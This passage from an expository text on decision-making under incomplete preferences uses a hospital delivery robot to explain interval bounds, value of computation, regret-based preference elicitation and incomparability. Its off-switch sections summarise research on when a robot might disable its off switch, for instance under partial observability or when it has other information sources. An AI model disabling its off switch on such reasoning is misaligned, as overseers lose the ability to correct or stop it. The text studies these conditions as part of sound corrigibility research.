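How quickly the bounds close depends on the model. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives a guarantee for Markov chains, which are MDPs with no choice of action. Let δ be the smallest transition probability, and let k be the number of steps on the shortest path to a settled outcome from the state furthest away. Every k rounds then multiply the guaranteed maximum width by at most 1 − δᵏ. If k is 10 and δ is one half, halving that width takes about 7,100 rounds. The actual width can shrink much faster. For the door, the guaranteed reduction is only 10% per round, while the actual reduction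 is 60%. Still, a robot with a deadline cannot count on its bounds separating in time.

In some models the upper bound never falls far enough. If the robot can move back and forth between two corridors forever, the estimate of 1 for each corridor keeps the estimate for the other at 1. Wu and Koutsoukos (2007), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, note that one can find such sets of states in polynomial time and replace each set with a single state.

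### Which patterns intervals can produce

A strict preference relation is an interval order if each option can be given an interval so that one option is preferred to another exactly when its interval lies wholly above the other's. If all the intervals have the same length, the relation is a semiorder. The score-based reading of the robot's case was a semiorder, and it failed once the robot could also bring the ward a blanket. Intervals of different lengths avoid this problem because the delivery with the blanket could have bounds of [9, 10], which are above those of M+ and still overlap those of L.

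*A Simple Proof Characterizing Interval Orders* (2017) recounts Peter Fishburn's theorem on which partial orders can be represented by intervals of any length. A partial order can be represented this way, and is called an interval order, exactly when it doesn't contain two ranked pairs in which no outcome from one pair is ranked against an outcome from the other. Suppose the robot could deliver the sample with its paperwork (L+), that L+ is better than L and M+ better than M, and that neither sample delivery is ranked against either medicine delivery. No intervals can represent these preferences, because any that put L+ above L and M+ above M would also rank a sample delivery against a medicine delivery. If L's upper bound is no higher than M's, it is below M+'s lower bound, which makes M+ better than L. If L's upper bound is higher than M's, then M's upper bound is below L+'s lower bound,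 which makes L+ better than M.

So a planner that compares separate intervals can never produce this pattern, however early it stops, though a user's own preferences may well have it. But the test applies only to that kind of planner. Suppose M is worth between 6 and 9 and the post adds between 1 and 2. M+ is then worth between 7 and 11, so the intervals overlap, even though M+ is certainly better by at least 1. A planner that bounds the difference between two options will find rankings that comparing separate intervals would miss, so it can rank the options within each of two pairs without ranking any option in one pair against any option in the other.

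### Intervals that more computing cannot close

The bounds of [5, 11] on L could instead come from not knowing how often the lift is free. Suppose the sample is worth 12 if it arrives before the laboratory closes and 2 if it arrives late, and that it arrives in time only if the lift is free. If the robot knows only that the lift is free between 30% and 90% of the time, L is worth between 5 and 11. The robot would have to observe the lift to narrow these bounds, because further computation won't.

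Givan, Leach and Dean gave such problems a general form in *Bounded-parameter Markov decision processes* (2000). Their models use intervals instead of exact transition probabilities and rewards. Each model represents a set of ordinary MDPs, one for every way of picking numbers from the intervals so that the probabilities add up to 1. A policy's value is also an interval, from the policy's lowest value across those MDPs to its highest.

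Tewari and Bartlett remark in *Bounded Parameter Markov Decision Processes with Average Reward Criterion* that it is then not straightforward to say what an optimal policy is. The usual approach is to rank overlapping intervals by convention, and Wu and Koutsoukos set out two conventions. The optimistic one compares upper bounds and uses lower bounds only to break ties, while the pessimistic one compares lower bounds first. For the robot, the optimistic convention gives the order L, M+, M, N, and the pessimistic one gives M+, M, L, N. Both orders are among the five completions of the user's preferences and keep M+ above M, but each also ranks L against the medicine, which the bounds do not justify.

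Pessimism has a practical advantage. Dean, Givan and Leach report in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first appeared in 1997) that the pessimistic policy achieves at least its lower bound in every MDP in the set. In the robot's case, this policy selects M+, which guarantees 7.5, the highest guarantee of any delivery.

The two sorts of interval can occur together. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses an algorithm that assumes the least favourable probabilities within the given intervals at each round and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the resulting value. The distance between these bounds reflects unfinished computation. Even if the bounds met, the robot would know only the worst-case value, not how often the lift is really free.

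### When another second is worth it

Whether a planner should keep computing depends on how much the result could improve its decision. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald formalized this in the early 1990s as the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computing involved. When no available computation has a positive value, the planner should stop and take the action that currently looks best. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this stopping rule to language models.

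Suppose M+ is worth 8 in expectation, and one more second of computing would show whether L is worth 10 or 6, which are equally likely. If the robot acts now, it can expect 8 from either delivery. If it computes first, it will take L when L is worth 10 and M+ otherwise, for an average of 9. Computing for the extra second is therefore better if the delay reduces the expected value by less than 1.

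Thinking longer helps only if it might lead the robot to a better choice. Working out where M lies between 6 and 7 would not help, because M+ is better wherever M lies in that range, so the robot should spend its time on L. It also has to measure the loss from delay on the same scale as the deliveries, and that loss may not grow steadily. If the doors close in ten seconds, the robot loses almost nothing by using the first second, but it loses the whole delivery by using the last.

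This calculation needs probabilities for the computation's possible results, which bounds do not provide. But the bounds do show that the robot would lose at most 3.5 by taking M+ now, so it should do so if further delay would lose more than that.

The value of computation is hard to calculate because it assumes the planner will continue optimally, and the benefit of one step may depend on the steps after it. *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) describes the calculation as intractable in general and lists some approximations. One values each computation as if the planner had to act immediately afterwards. Another breaks the problem into smaller ones, each about a single action and its best alternative.

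The first approximation can stop too soon. Suppose instead that L is worth 11 if two independent checks both turn out well and 5 otherwise, and that each check has an even chance of turning out well. L's expected value is then 6.5, so M+, which is worth 8, looks better. A good first check raises L's expected value to 8, the same as M+, and a bad one lowers it to 5. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore calculates no benefit from the first check. But both checks turn out well one time in four, and the robot then gets 11 instead of 8, an average gain of 0.75. If each check reduces the final value by 0.2, and the robot makes the second only when the first goes well, the average reduction is 0.3, so the checks are worth making.

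### Deciding how long to decide

*Learning to select computations* treats the choice of computations as a second MDP. Its states are the planner's beliefs, and its actions are the computations the planner could perform, plus stopping. But solving this MDP also takes time, so the planner might then have to decide whether solving it is worth the time, whether making that decision is worth the time, and so on.

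No planner can complete this regress, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that even the first step is intractable to solve optimally. The paper adds that some reasoning about what to compute can do better than either no such reasoning or an attempt to do it optimally. Choosing computations at random takes the least effort and gives the worst results, while methods that look one step ahead have outperformed planners that do not reason about their computations.

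The higher levels may also matter less, because the decision whether to keep computing is hardest when the benefit and the loss are close, and a mistake then does the least damage. Suppose another second of computing brings a benefit of 1 and a loss of 0.9. A robot that wrongly skips it misses a net gain of only 0.1. If the loss is 1.1, a robot that wrongly goes ahead ends up only 0.1 worse off. There is therefore little point in thinking about the decision for long, and a crude rule such as "compute for at most five seconds, then act" will often be good enough.

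This reasoning assumes that the robot knows roughly how much it loses by delaying. If it believes that the doors will stay open for ten seconds and they close after two, it loses far more than 0.1. That is a reason to leave a margin before any deadline and to work out the stopping rule in advance, while the robot is charging and delay does almost no harm. The robot can then follow the rule on the trip without spending time evaluating it.

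### Storing fewer comparisons

Memory, by contrast, runs out because of the number of comparisons. Ten goals form 45 pairs, but the 1,023 non-empty sets of those goals form 522,753 pairs.

A pair can stand in one of four relations, which takes two bits to record. With ten goals, the whole table fits in about 131 kilobytes, so the user's time runs out long before the robot's memory does. With twenty goals, there are about 550 billion pairs, and the table needs roughly 137 gigabytes.

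A planner can avoid the full table by storing only some comparisons and inferring the rest when it needs them. The robot needs to store only that M+ is better than M, M is better than N, and L is better than N. For a complete ranking of all 1,023 sets without ties, the 1,022 comparisons between neighbours are enough. But each inference takes time, which the robot may not have when the doors are closing.

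It could also store two complete rankings and count one outcome as better only if it is higher in both. For the robot's four deliveries, the optimistic and pessimistic orders above reproduce the preferences exactly. Both rank M+ above M and everything else above N, but they disagree about L against M and M+. Two rankings of 1,023 sets would take 2,046 positions, although some incomplete preferences need more than two rankings.

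Storing a lower and an upper bound on the value of each goal takes still less space, twenty numbers for ten goals. To compare two sets of goals, the planner adds up the bounds in each set, leaving out goals that both sets contain because they contribute the same amount to each. This works only if the value of a set is the sum of the values of its goals, which is not true of two boxes of medicine for a patient who needs only one, where adding would overvalue the second box.

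The model of the hospital may also be too large to store or solve. Dean and colleagues shrink a model by grouping states that behave almost alike. Two states may share a group only if their rewards differ by at most a chosen amount ε and, for every action, so do their probabilities of moving into any given group. A larger ε generally allows fewer groups but widens the intervals for rewards and probabilities. For example, forty corridors, each with an exact probability of being blocked in the original model, might become one state with a 5% to 10% chance. Any rankings lost through grouping are due to limited memory, and the planner can recover them by splitting the groups again. Until then, the pessimistic policy for the small model still guarantees its lower bound in the original one.

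### When the robot loses contact

Kulkarni and Fu illustrate inescapability with a robot that has lost contact with a server. If the server holds the user's preferences, the robot can use only those it stored before the connection failed. So before leaving, it should download the comparisons between the options it is likely to face, and set a default for when those comparisons don't determine a choice.

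The default should be a maximal option. M+ is a better default here than stopping, because the pessimistic ordering selects it and it guarantees 7.5. Fixing it in advance also means the robot does not need to spend its last few seconds choosing between L and M+. Many machines stop when something goes wrong, but that is sensible only where acting could do harm that waiting would not. For this robot, stopping means N, which is worse than every delivery.

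Until it has to commit, the robot should prefer actions that it can reverse or that both deliveries require. If the laboratory and the ward lie along the same corridor, it can load the sample as well as the medicine and post, set off, and keep trying to reconnect until the corridor divides. Suppose the connection has a 40% chance of returning by then, and the robot could then learn from the server whether L is worth 10 or 6. Since that information is worth 1, keeping both deliveries possible is worth 0.4, and the robot should accept a detour or delay that reduces the value of the outcome by less than this. The value of asking the user instead depends on the answers she might give. If the laboratory is about to close, waiting at the charging point is not reversible, because the robot could miss the chance to deliver the sample.

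Once the corridor divides, the robot should take the default and keep to it. Turning back could leave too little charge for either delivery, and a rule that avoids such reversals requires remembering the options already given up. The robot should also record that it delivered M+ by default. Otherwise, someone reading its log later may conclude that the user prefers the medicine and post to the sample, though she never said so.

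## Choosing when the user's preferences are partly unknown

The hospital robot is now at its charging point, with a working connection and the whole afternoon free. It has inferred all it can from its user's past rulings but still can't rank the sample (L) against the medicine and post (M+). Suppose the user does have a preference between them but has never mentioned it. The robot can act on a guess or ask her.

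It can represent its ignorance as the set of all utility functions that fit her answers so far. Each new answer removes the functions that don't fit it. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that only two candidates remain. The sample matters most under Candidate 1, and the ward's delivery matters most under Candidate 2. Both rank M+ above the medicine alone (M), and every delivery above delivering nothing (N), because the user has already stated those preferences.

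| Delivery | Value under Candidate 1 | Value under Candidate 2 | Lowest value | Largest regret | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| M | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| M+ | 7 | 9 | 7 | 3 | 8 |
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

### Expected utility, maximin and minimax regret

If the robot can assign probabilities to the candidates before it asks anything (its prior), it can choose the delivery with the highest expected utility. If Candidate 1 has probability p, the expected utility of L is 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p, and that of M+ is 7p + 9(1 − p) = 9 − 2p. L is better only if p is above 0.625, so at even odds the robot should choose M+.

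Two other rules need no probabilities. Under maximin, the robot chooses the option whose lowest value is highest, which is M+ with 7. Under minimax regret, it chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret under a candidate is the value of the best option under that candidate minus the value of the option chosen. L has no regret under Candidate 1 and a regret of 5 under Candidate 2, while M+ has a regret of 3 under Candidate 1 and none under Candidate 2, so the robot again chooses M+.

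The two rules can lead to different choices. If L were worth 6.5 under Candidate 2 instead of 4, maximin would still select M+, because 7 is more than 6.5. But L's largest regret would be only 2.5, so minimax regret would select L. Maximin ignores the possibility that L is worth 10. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret partly because it penalises a plan for a low value only where another plan would have done better.

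Minimax regret is odd in its own way, because adding an option that the robot won't choose can change what it does choose. Suppose the robot could also run an errand worth 13 under Candidate 1 and 0 under Candidate 2. The largest regret of M+ rises to 6, L's stays at 5, and the new errand's is 9, so the robot switches from M+ to L. This violates property alpha, because L is chosen from the larger menu but not from the smaller one.

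Both minimax regret and expected utility also require the candidates to share a scale. Doubling every number under Candidate 1 leaves its preferences unchanged, even over gambles, but raises the largest regret of M+ to 6 and makes L the expected-utility choice at even odds. The designer can prevent this by giving two reference outcomes the same values under every candidate, such as 0 for N and 12 for a hypothetical trip that completes both errands. The robot can then ask whether the user would prefer L for certain or equal chances of the completed trip and N. If she prefers L, it is worth more than 6. However, the reference values are a convention, and different values could change the choice.

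### What an answer is worth

If the two candidates are equally likely, M+ has an average value of 8. If the robot asks first and the user answers truthfully, it delivers L under Candidate 1, with a value of 10, and M+ under Candidate 2, with a value of 9, for an average of 9.5. Asking is therefore worth up to 1.5, and the robot should ask if the burden on the user is less than that. The calculation is the same as for the value of computation, with the user's answer in place of a computed result.

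The value of asking depends on the prior. It is 3p while M+ is the better guess and 5(1 − p) once L is, so it peaks at 1.875 when p is 0.625. The robot is most uncertain about the user at even odds, but it gains most from an answer when the two deliveries have the same expected value. A robot that always asked the question that most reduced its uncertainty could therefore choose a less useful one. For example, it might have no idea whether she values the post at 1 or at 2, but at even odds the answer wouldn't change its choice, because it should take M+ either way.

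*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that uses a large language model and makes this calculation. The assistant keeps a weighted list of guesses, in ordinary language, about what the user wants. When considering a question, it simulates the user's answer under these guesses and estimates how well it could then act. It asks only if that estimate, minus the burden on the user of reading and replying, is higher than the value of acting immediately.

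On a benchmark of household tasks, this assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about six percentage points better than an assistant that always asked. Models that only reasoned at length did not adapt well, and asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. In these tests, a language model played a user with a definite intention from the start, so the results provide little evidence about people who have not made up their minds.

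The same assistant can allow for the user correcting it afterwards. In a question-answering test where corrections took little effort, it often calculated that asking first brought no benefit. The hospital robot has enough charge for only one trip, so a correction after delivery comes too late. But the robot can announce that it is about to take M+ and give the user time to object. Suppose that each reply she has to make subtracts 0.5 from the value of the outcome and that reading subtracts nothing. Asking then yields 9.5 − 0.5 = 9, while announcing yields 9.25, because she has to reply only under Candidate 1.

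### Choosing questions without probabilities

Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed a way to choose questions using regret alone. *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains* (2015) outlines the procedure. The planner computes the minimax regret over all utility functions still possible, asks a question, adds the answer as a constraint, and recomputes the regret.

Suppose the robot knows only that L is worth between 4 and 10 and M+ between 7 and 9. If it takes M+, it can lose at most 3. It asks the user whether L is worth at least 7, the midpoint of L's range. If the answer is no, M+ is certainly the right choice. If it is yes, the robot switches to L and can lose at most 2. It can then ask whether L is worth at least 8.5. If so, the largest possible loss falls to 0.5. Otherwise, M+ is again the safer choice, and the robot can lose at most 1.5 by taking it.

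So the first question lowers the worst case by at least 1 and the second by at least 0.5. The robot can stop when the remaining regret is small enough to accept, or when the reduction it expects from another question doesn't justify the burden on the user. *UCP-Networks* (2013), which Boutilier, Fahiem Bacchus and Ronen Brafman first presented in 2001, notes that many questions could narrow down a utility function, but each one burdens the user. It recommends minimax regret as reasonable when there is no information about probabilities. When there is such information, ignoring it can lead to unnecessary questions. If the robot is almost sure that L is worth about 5, a worst case in which L is worth 10 hardly justifies interrupting a nurse.

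*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) notes that the method bounds the loss after the user has answered, but does not bound in advance how many questions it will take to reach a chosen target. A low regret also doesn't mean that the planner has learned the user's utilities. After a single "no", the robot knows that M+ beats L, but L could still be worth anything from 4 to 7. If tomorrow it has to compare L with a new errand worth 5.5, it will need another question. Someone who expects many different menus may therefore prefer to estimate the utilities directly, even if this takes more questions at the start.

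### MDPs with unknown rewards

An MDP usually represents the user's preferences as rewards, one number for each action in each state. Few people could write down all these numbers, and users may confuse the reward for being in a state with the value of what they can do from there. Regan and Boutilier apply minimax regret to this problem.

A policy determines how often the robot can expect to take each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Call this list of frequencies f and the list of rewards r. The policy's value is then r · f, the sum of each frequency times its reward. If ℛ is the set of reward functions that remain possible, the definition has three steps:

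- Regret under one reward function: R(f, r) = max over g of (r · g − r · f), where g is any rival policy.
- Largest regret of a policy: MR(f) = max over r in ℛ of R(f, r).
- Minimax regret: the smallest MR(f) that any policy achieves.

A planner can't compute this one step at a time, as it would an ordinary MDP, because the worst-case reward for the same action might then differ from step to step. Regan and Boutilier's algorithm starts with a few pairs, each consisting of a reward function and a rival policy, and finds the policy with the least regret against them. It then searches for the pair against which this policy does worst, adds that pair, and repeats until the search finds nothing worse. The search is slow for large models, but a simplified version had an average error in minimax regret of well under 10%.

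The user answers questions about whether a reward is at least b, the midpoint of its current range. Regan and Boutilier compare two ways to pick the reward. One picks the reward with the widest range. The other multiplies each range by how often the current policy, or its worst rival, collects that reward, and picks the largest product. If the hospital has a closed wing that no sensible route enters, only the first method might lead to a question about it.

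In tests of both methods on 20 random MDPs, each with ten states, five actions and 50 unknown rewards, the second method found a near-optimal policy in fewer than 50 questions and a provably optimal one in fewer than 100 on average. It did so while reducing the combined width of the reward ranges only to 67.8% of its original value, compared with 15.6% for the widest-range method. The second method asked no questions about most rewards and as many as eight about a few.

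In a larger test, the planner divided three units of computing resource between two servers with changing demand. The model had 90 states and ten actions, giving 900 state-action pairs. With the regret method, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned about 12% of the rewards. When maximin policies guided the same way of picking questions, the questions covered 68% of the rewards. In the random MDPs, the regret method asked more useful questions, so it even found policies with better worst-case values than maximin did, except at the very start.

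The answers in these experiments came from a known reward function and were always correct. Two hundred questions may be acceptable when a server answers them by running simulations, but a nurse would give up long before that. People also make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward function, which invalidates the calculated bound on regret. Regan and Boutilier list noisy answers as future work.

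### Returning several plans

A user who can't describe her preferences may still recognise a plan she likes. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2011) proposes that the planner return a small set of plans and let her choose. A larger set is more likely to contain her favourite, but even one plan can take a long time to compute, and she may be unable to inspect dozens.

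How to choose the set depends on what information the planner has. Suppose it has a list of the attributes that matter to the user but not their relative weights. A business traveller, for example, may care much more about a flight's duration than its price but be unable to say how much more. Given a probability distribution over the weights, Nguyen and colleagues score a set by averaging the value of its best plan under each possible weighting. In the robot's case, with the two candidates equally likely, {L, M+} scores 9.5 and {M, M+} only 8, because M never beats M+. Showing the user L and M+ is worth exactly as much as asking her which she prefers.

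One proposal for a planner that knows nothing about the user's preferences is to return plans that differ as much as possible. The planner can compare the plans' actions, the states they pass through, or their causal links, which record how one action makes another possible. Comparing actions needs no further information about the problem. Comparing states works for plans in quite different formats, but requires simulating each plan.

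They assume that the user is less likely to value plans equally if they differ in these ways, so a varied set is more likely to include one that she ranks highly. This seems plausible, but it is only a rule of thumb. The robot's trips to the laboratory and the ward share hardly any actions, so {L, M} looks about as varied as {L, M+}. A planner that relied on variety alone might offer the medicine without the post. It should therefore discard every plan already known to be worse than another before looking for variety.

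Returning several plans suits choices such as booking a journey, where the user has time to compare them and the differences are hard to put into a question. For the robot, asking the user directly about L and M+ would be simpler.

### A reason to defer

A robot that is uncertain about its user's preferences has a reason to let her overrule it, as well as a reason to ask. In an assistance game, which formalizes this idea, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot updates its belief about her goals whenever she acts.

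What the robot learns from a user's action depends on what she would have done with different goals, so *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) treats the robot's belief as depending on her entire policy. If the user loads the sample onto the robot herself, this is strong evidence for Candidate 1 only if she would have loaded the medicine under Candidate 2. It is weak evidence if she chose the sample because it was nearer. Solving an assistance game therefore requires a model of how people behave. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles both problems in a version of *Minecraft*, where an assistant helps a person build a structure without knowing beforehand what it will be.

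Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a minimal case. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it proceed or switches it off. A rational person lets it proceed when U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Compared with the better of acting at once and switching off, waiting then gains

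Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)}.

Neither term can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting. If it thinks the action might be good and might be bad, both terms are positive and waiting is strictly better. The person stops the robot only when stopping is better for her, which is also the robot's goal.

In the hospital example, let U be the amount by which M+ exceeds L, and suppose the robot takes the sample if the user stops it. U is −3 under Candidate 1 and 5 under Candidate 2. At even odds the two terms are 2.5 and 1.5, so Δ is 1.5. This equals the value of asking, because the user's decision to stop the robot or let it proceed gives the robot the same information as an answer would.

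### When the reason to defer disappears

The result assumes that the user decides correctly. Suppose instead that she makes the right decision with probability q under either candidate. Waiting then gains 4q − 2.5 over taking M+ at once, which is 1.1 if q is 0.9 and zero if q is 0.625. Below 0.625, the robot expects to serve her better by not giving her the decision. Asking her a question is safer in this respect, because the robot can ignore an answer it considers unreliable.

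Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general condition for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person lets the action proceed, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow U. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her interruptions came at random. When the robot is certain, σ² is zero, so any chance that she wrongly overrules it is a reason not to wait. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

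In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) reach the same conclusion for a robot that learns the person's utilities from her past choices. In 1,000 simulations, they gave the robot 30 noisy comparisons and had it choose whether to act, do nothing or defer. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of her utilities never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes did, and the choice of approximation made little difference. Benavoli and colleagues also add a penalty for messages. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to a perfectly rational person, because it would incur the penalty for a message from which it expects to learn nothing.

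*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) finds that an AI system can have new reasons to disable its off switch when it and a person each observe only part of the situation. For example, the robot may know that the lift to the ward is out of order while its user does not. If she insists on M+, her decision reflects a mistake about the lift as well as her preferences. If she observes everything the robot observes and decides rationally, the robot can always defer to her.

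Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another exception. In their model, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about its objective. If the robot had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from them, and then decide for itself.

In simulations, exaggerating a robot's uncertainty about its user's preferences strengthened its incentive to wait. Beyond a certain point, it also made the robot less useful, especially when there were many actions to choose from, because a robot that doubts everything it has learned about its user has no good way to decide what to propose.

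### Does a prior hide the gap?

One might object that assigning probabilities to the candidates implicitly makes the comparison that the user never made. With equal probabilities, the averages rank M+ first, L and M tied for second, and N last. This ranking is one of the five completions of her stated preferences, and it treats the sample and the medicine as equally good, though she never said they were.

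The objection is largely right for a robot that can learn nothing more about the user's preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent in a Markov decision process can then replace its distribution over reward functions with their average and behave in exactly the same way. Nobody could tell from its behaviour whether it was guessing or following a known ranking. But the robot still has to act, and the ranking it uses to choose under uncertainty need not be mistaken for the user's own preferences.

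A robot that can ask the user questions can work out that an answer is worth 1.5 if it stores both candidates and their probabilities. If it stored only the averages, 7 and 8, it would have no reason to ask, because it would treat M+ as certainly better by 1. So using a prior loses the information that the preferences are partly unknown only if the designer discards the prior after taking the average.

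It is harder to say where the probabilities come from. If the robot can justify only the claim that p lies between 0.4 and 0.7, then M+ could be better by up to 1.8 or worse by up to 0.6, so the robot again can't rank the pair. It could use regret here too and choose M+, which risks a loss of at most 0.6 rather than 1.8. This seems more honest than assuming that p is 0.5 just because the robot has no reason to pick another number.

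The objection is strongest when the user has no preference to discover. Every candidate ranks L against M+, so a prior over the candidates gives zero probability to the possibility that neither is better and they are not equally good. No answer from the user can then lead the robot to that conclusion.

### Forced answers

Suppose this is her situation and the robot requires an answer. She says "the sample", more or less at random. The robot takes L, which does no harm on this trip, since M+ would have been no better. But it now values L at 10 and M+ at 7, and may use these numbers in other decisions. If it infers that laboratory work generally comes first, it could deliver a routine sample before an urgent medicine, even though she could easily have compared those two. It may also give up something of value to take L today, then give up something more to switch back if she says "the medicine"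 next week.

Developers of language models commonly train them on forced choices, in which a person sees two responses and has to pick the better one. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that forced choices between incomparable options also weaken the robot's reason to defer. A person who cannot rank two options may choose differently on different occasions. A robot that assumes she has a complete ranking will treat the reversals as mistakes, and the more mistakes it attributes to her, the less it gains by letting her decide.

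The damage can extend to comparisons that she can make perfectly well. Suppose she gets 95% of those comparisons right, but half of all the robot's questions concern pairs she can't rank, where she picks at random. If the robot asks each question twice, her two answers will match about 90% of the time for pairs she can rank and 50% for pairs she can't, or 70% overall. A robot that estimates a single error rate will conclude that she is right about 82% of the time. In the hospital example, deferring to her then gains less than 0.8 instead of 1.3.

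However, reversals are not a dependable sign that someone has no ranking. Someone with no ranking may always pick the option at the top of the screen, and the robot will mistake this for a firm preference. Swapping the order of the options would reveal that habit, but not a habit of always favouring the ward. People also reverse themselves when they are tired or when two options are close in value.

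### Letting the user say "neither"

One remedy is to give the user a wider choice of answers, but the robot must interpret them correctly. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as indifference, by confining the reward to a narrow band around the number in the question. That works for a user who finds the two sides of the question nearly equal. But if the robot treated "I can't rank L against M" this way, it would record them as almost tied. Since the post adds more than the width of the band, the robot would rank M+ above L, another comparison she can't make.

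Benavoli and colleagues discuss a similar model, in which a person answers "neither" whenever the utilities of two options differ by no more than a threshold. They treat this as a limit on her ability to tell the options apart and distinguish it from proper incomparability, which they model with several utility functions. As we saw earlier, a threshold model doesn't fit the robot's user once the blanket is added to the post.

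In one example with two utility functions, the first option scores 9.1 and 8.88, and the second scores 9.47 and 3.05. The second is slightly better by one function and much worse by the other, so neither option eliminates the other. In the same study, a program used 100 simulated choices among 60 options to recover two functions that reproduced the choices, but only up to changes of scale that preserve each function's order. The study fixed the number of functions at two. With a real user, the planner would also have to work out how many functions it needs.

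An elicitation method for the robot could offer the following answers.

| Answer about L and M+ | What the robot records | Whether to ask again |
|---|---|---|
| "The sample" or "the medicine and post" | a strict preference; it drops the candidate that disagrees | no |
| "They are equally good" | a tie; it drops both candidates and needs new ones | no |
| "I can't say yet" | nothing about her preferences | yes, when she has had time or knows more |
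| "Neither, and more time won't help" | an unranked pair, with the reason she gave | only if the circumstances change |

After the last answer, the robot should keep both candidate functions but stop treating one as right and the other as wrong. Both may describe things that the user cares about, and together they represent preferences that are settled but incomplete. The robot should no longer average the functions using the old probabilities, which measured the chance that each was the true one.

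The designer can also allow for this answer in advance. Suppose the robot gives each candidate a probability of 0.4 and leaves 0.2 for the case where the user has no ranking. If neither delivery would be a mistake in that case, asking is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 instead of 1.5. If the burden of the question on her is greater than 1.2, the robot should take M+ without asking. Some people will say "neither" just to end the conversation, so the robot might check by slightly improving one of the deliveries and asking once more.

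## Choosing between outcomes that cannot be ranked

Suppose the hospital robot's user knows all the relevant facts, has had the afternoon to think, and says that she cannot rank the sample (L) against either the medicine (M) or the medicine with the post (M+). If no ranking exists, the robot should stop looking for one and choose in some other way. Philosophers disagree about whether she could be right, and much of the disagreement concerns one argument.

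### The small-improvement argument

Ronald de Sousa published an early version in 1974, about a woman torn between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, yet she does not prefer $1,500 to her virtue, and de Sousa concluded that the options were incomparable. The same steps apply to the robot's deliveries:

1. Neither L nor M is better than the other.
2. M+ is better than M.
3. M+ is not better than L.
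4. If two outcomes are equally good, each can stand in for the other in any comparison.

If L and M were equally good, M+ would therefore be better than L, which contradicts the third premise. If "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two outcomes can compare, then L and M are incomparable.

The definition of a preorder already ruled out a tie between incomparable outcomes in the user's stated preferences. The philosophers' argument is about the outcomes themselves, so its premises have to be true, and it isn't enough for the user to accept them.

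The premises must also compare the options in the same respect. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this respect the "covering consideration" and requires every comparison in the argument to share it. If only the patients' health matters, the post does not make M+ better than M, and the argument fails. The argument works if the trip's overall good is what matters and the post adds to that good.

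### Running the argument backwards

The principle that equals can replace equals implies a form of transitivity. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, points out that one can keep the three judgements about L, M and M+ and assume completeness instead. Since neither L nor M is better, they must then be equally good. M+ is better than M, and M is as good as L, but M+ is not better than L, so transitivity fails. The judgements therefore count against transitivity as much as against completeness, and anyone who uses them to reject completeness needs a separate reason to trust transitivity more. Raleigh also cites a 2016 experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people would violate transitivity in such cases.

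The logical point is correct, but it changes little about this trip, because L and M+ are the only unbeaten deliveries on either view. However, giving up transitivity has the same drawback as counting unranked pairs as ties, because later calculations may treat tied outcomes as interchangeable. Ordinary planning algorithms do this constantly, since they summarize everything the robot could do from a state in a single number. This gives a planner a practical reason to give up completeness instead, though it proves nothing about value.

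### A ranking that nobody has found

Another objection, made by Donald Regan in 1989, is that a fully rational person would never be justified in making the three judgements together and should conclude only that she is uncertain. This is plausible because the most convincing examples involve outcomes of very different kinds, which people find hard to compare. A user who says that neither delivery is better may know only that she can't tell which is better.

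Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes coffee and tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better to her than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. She does not seem to be ignorant of anything relevant, since the comparison is about how the drinks taste to her. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang extends the point to a choice between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year.

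The user has no such authority over whether a stranger's diagnosis matters more than another stranger's pain. For cases like this, Chang imagines a philosophy department comparing the published work of two job candidates. After reading everything and consulting widely, the committee concludes that neither has shown more talent. Chang argues that its members have positive evidence for this conclusion, and that anyone who thinks them mistaken must explain why careful people make the same mistake so often. One possible explanation is that people who find no difference after a long search tend to infer that there is none, when their judgement may be too coarse to detect a small one.

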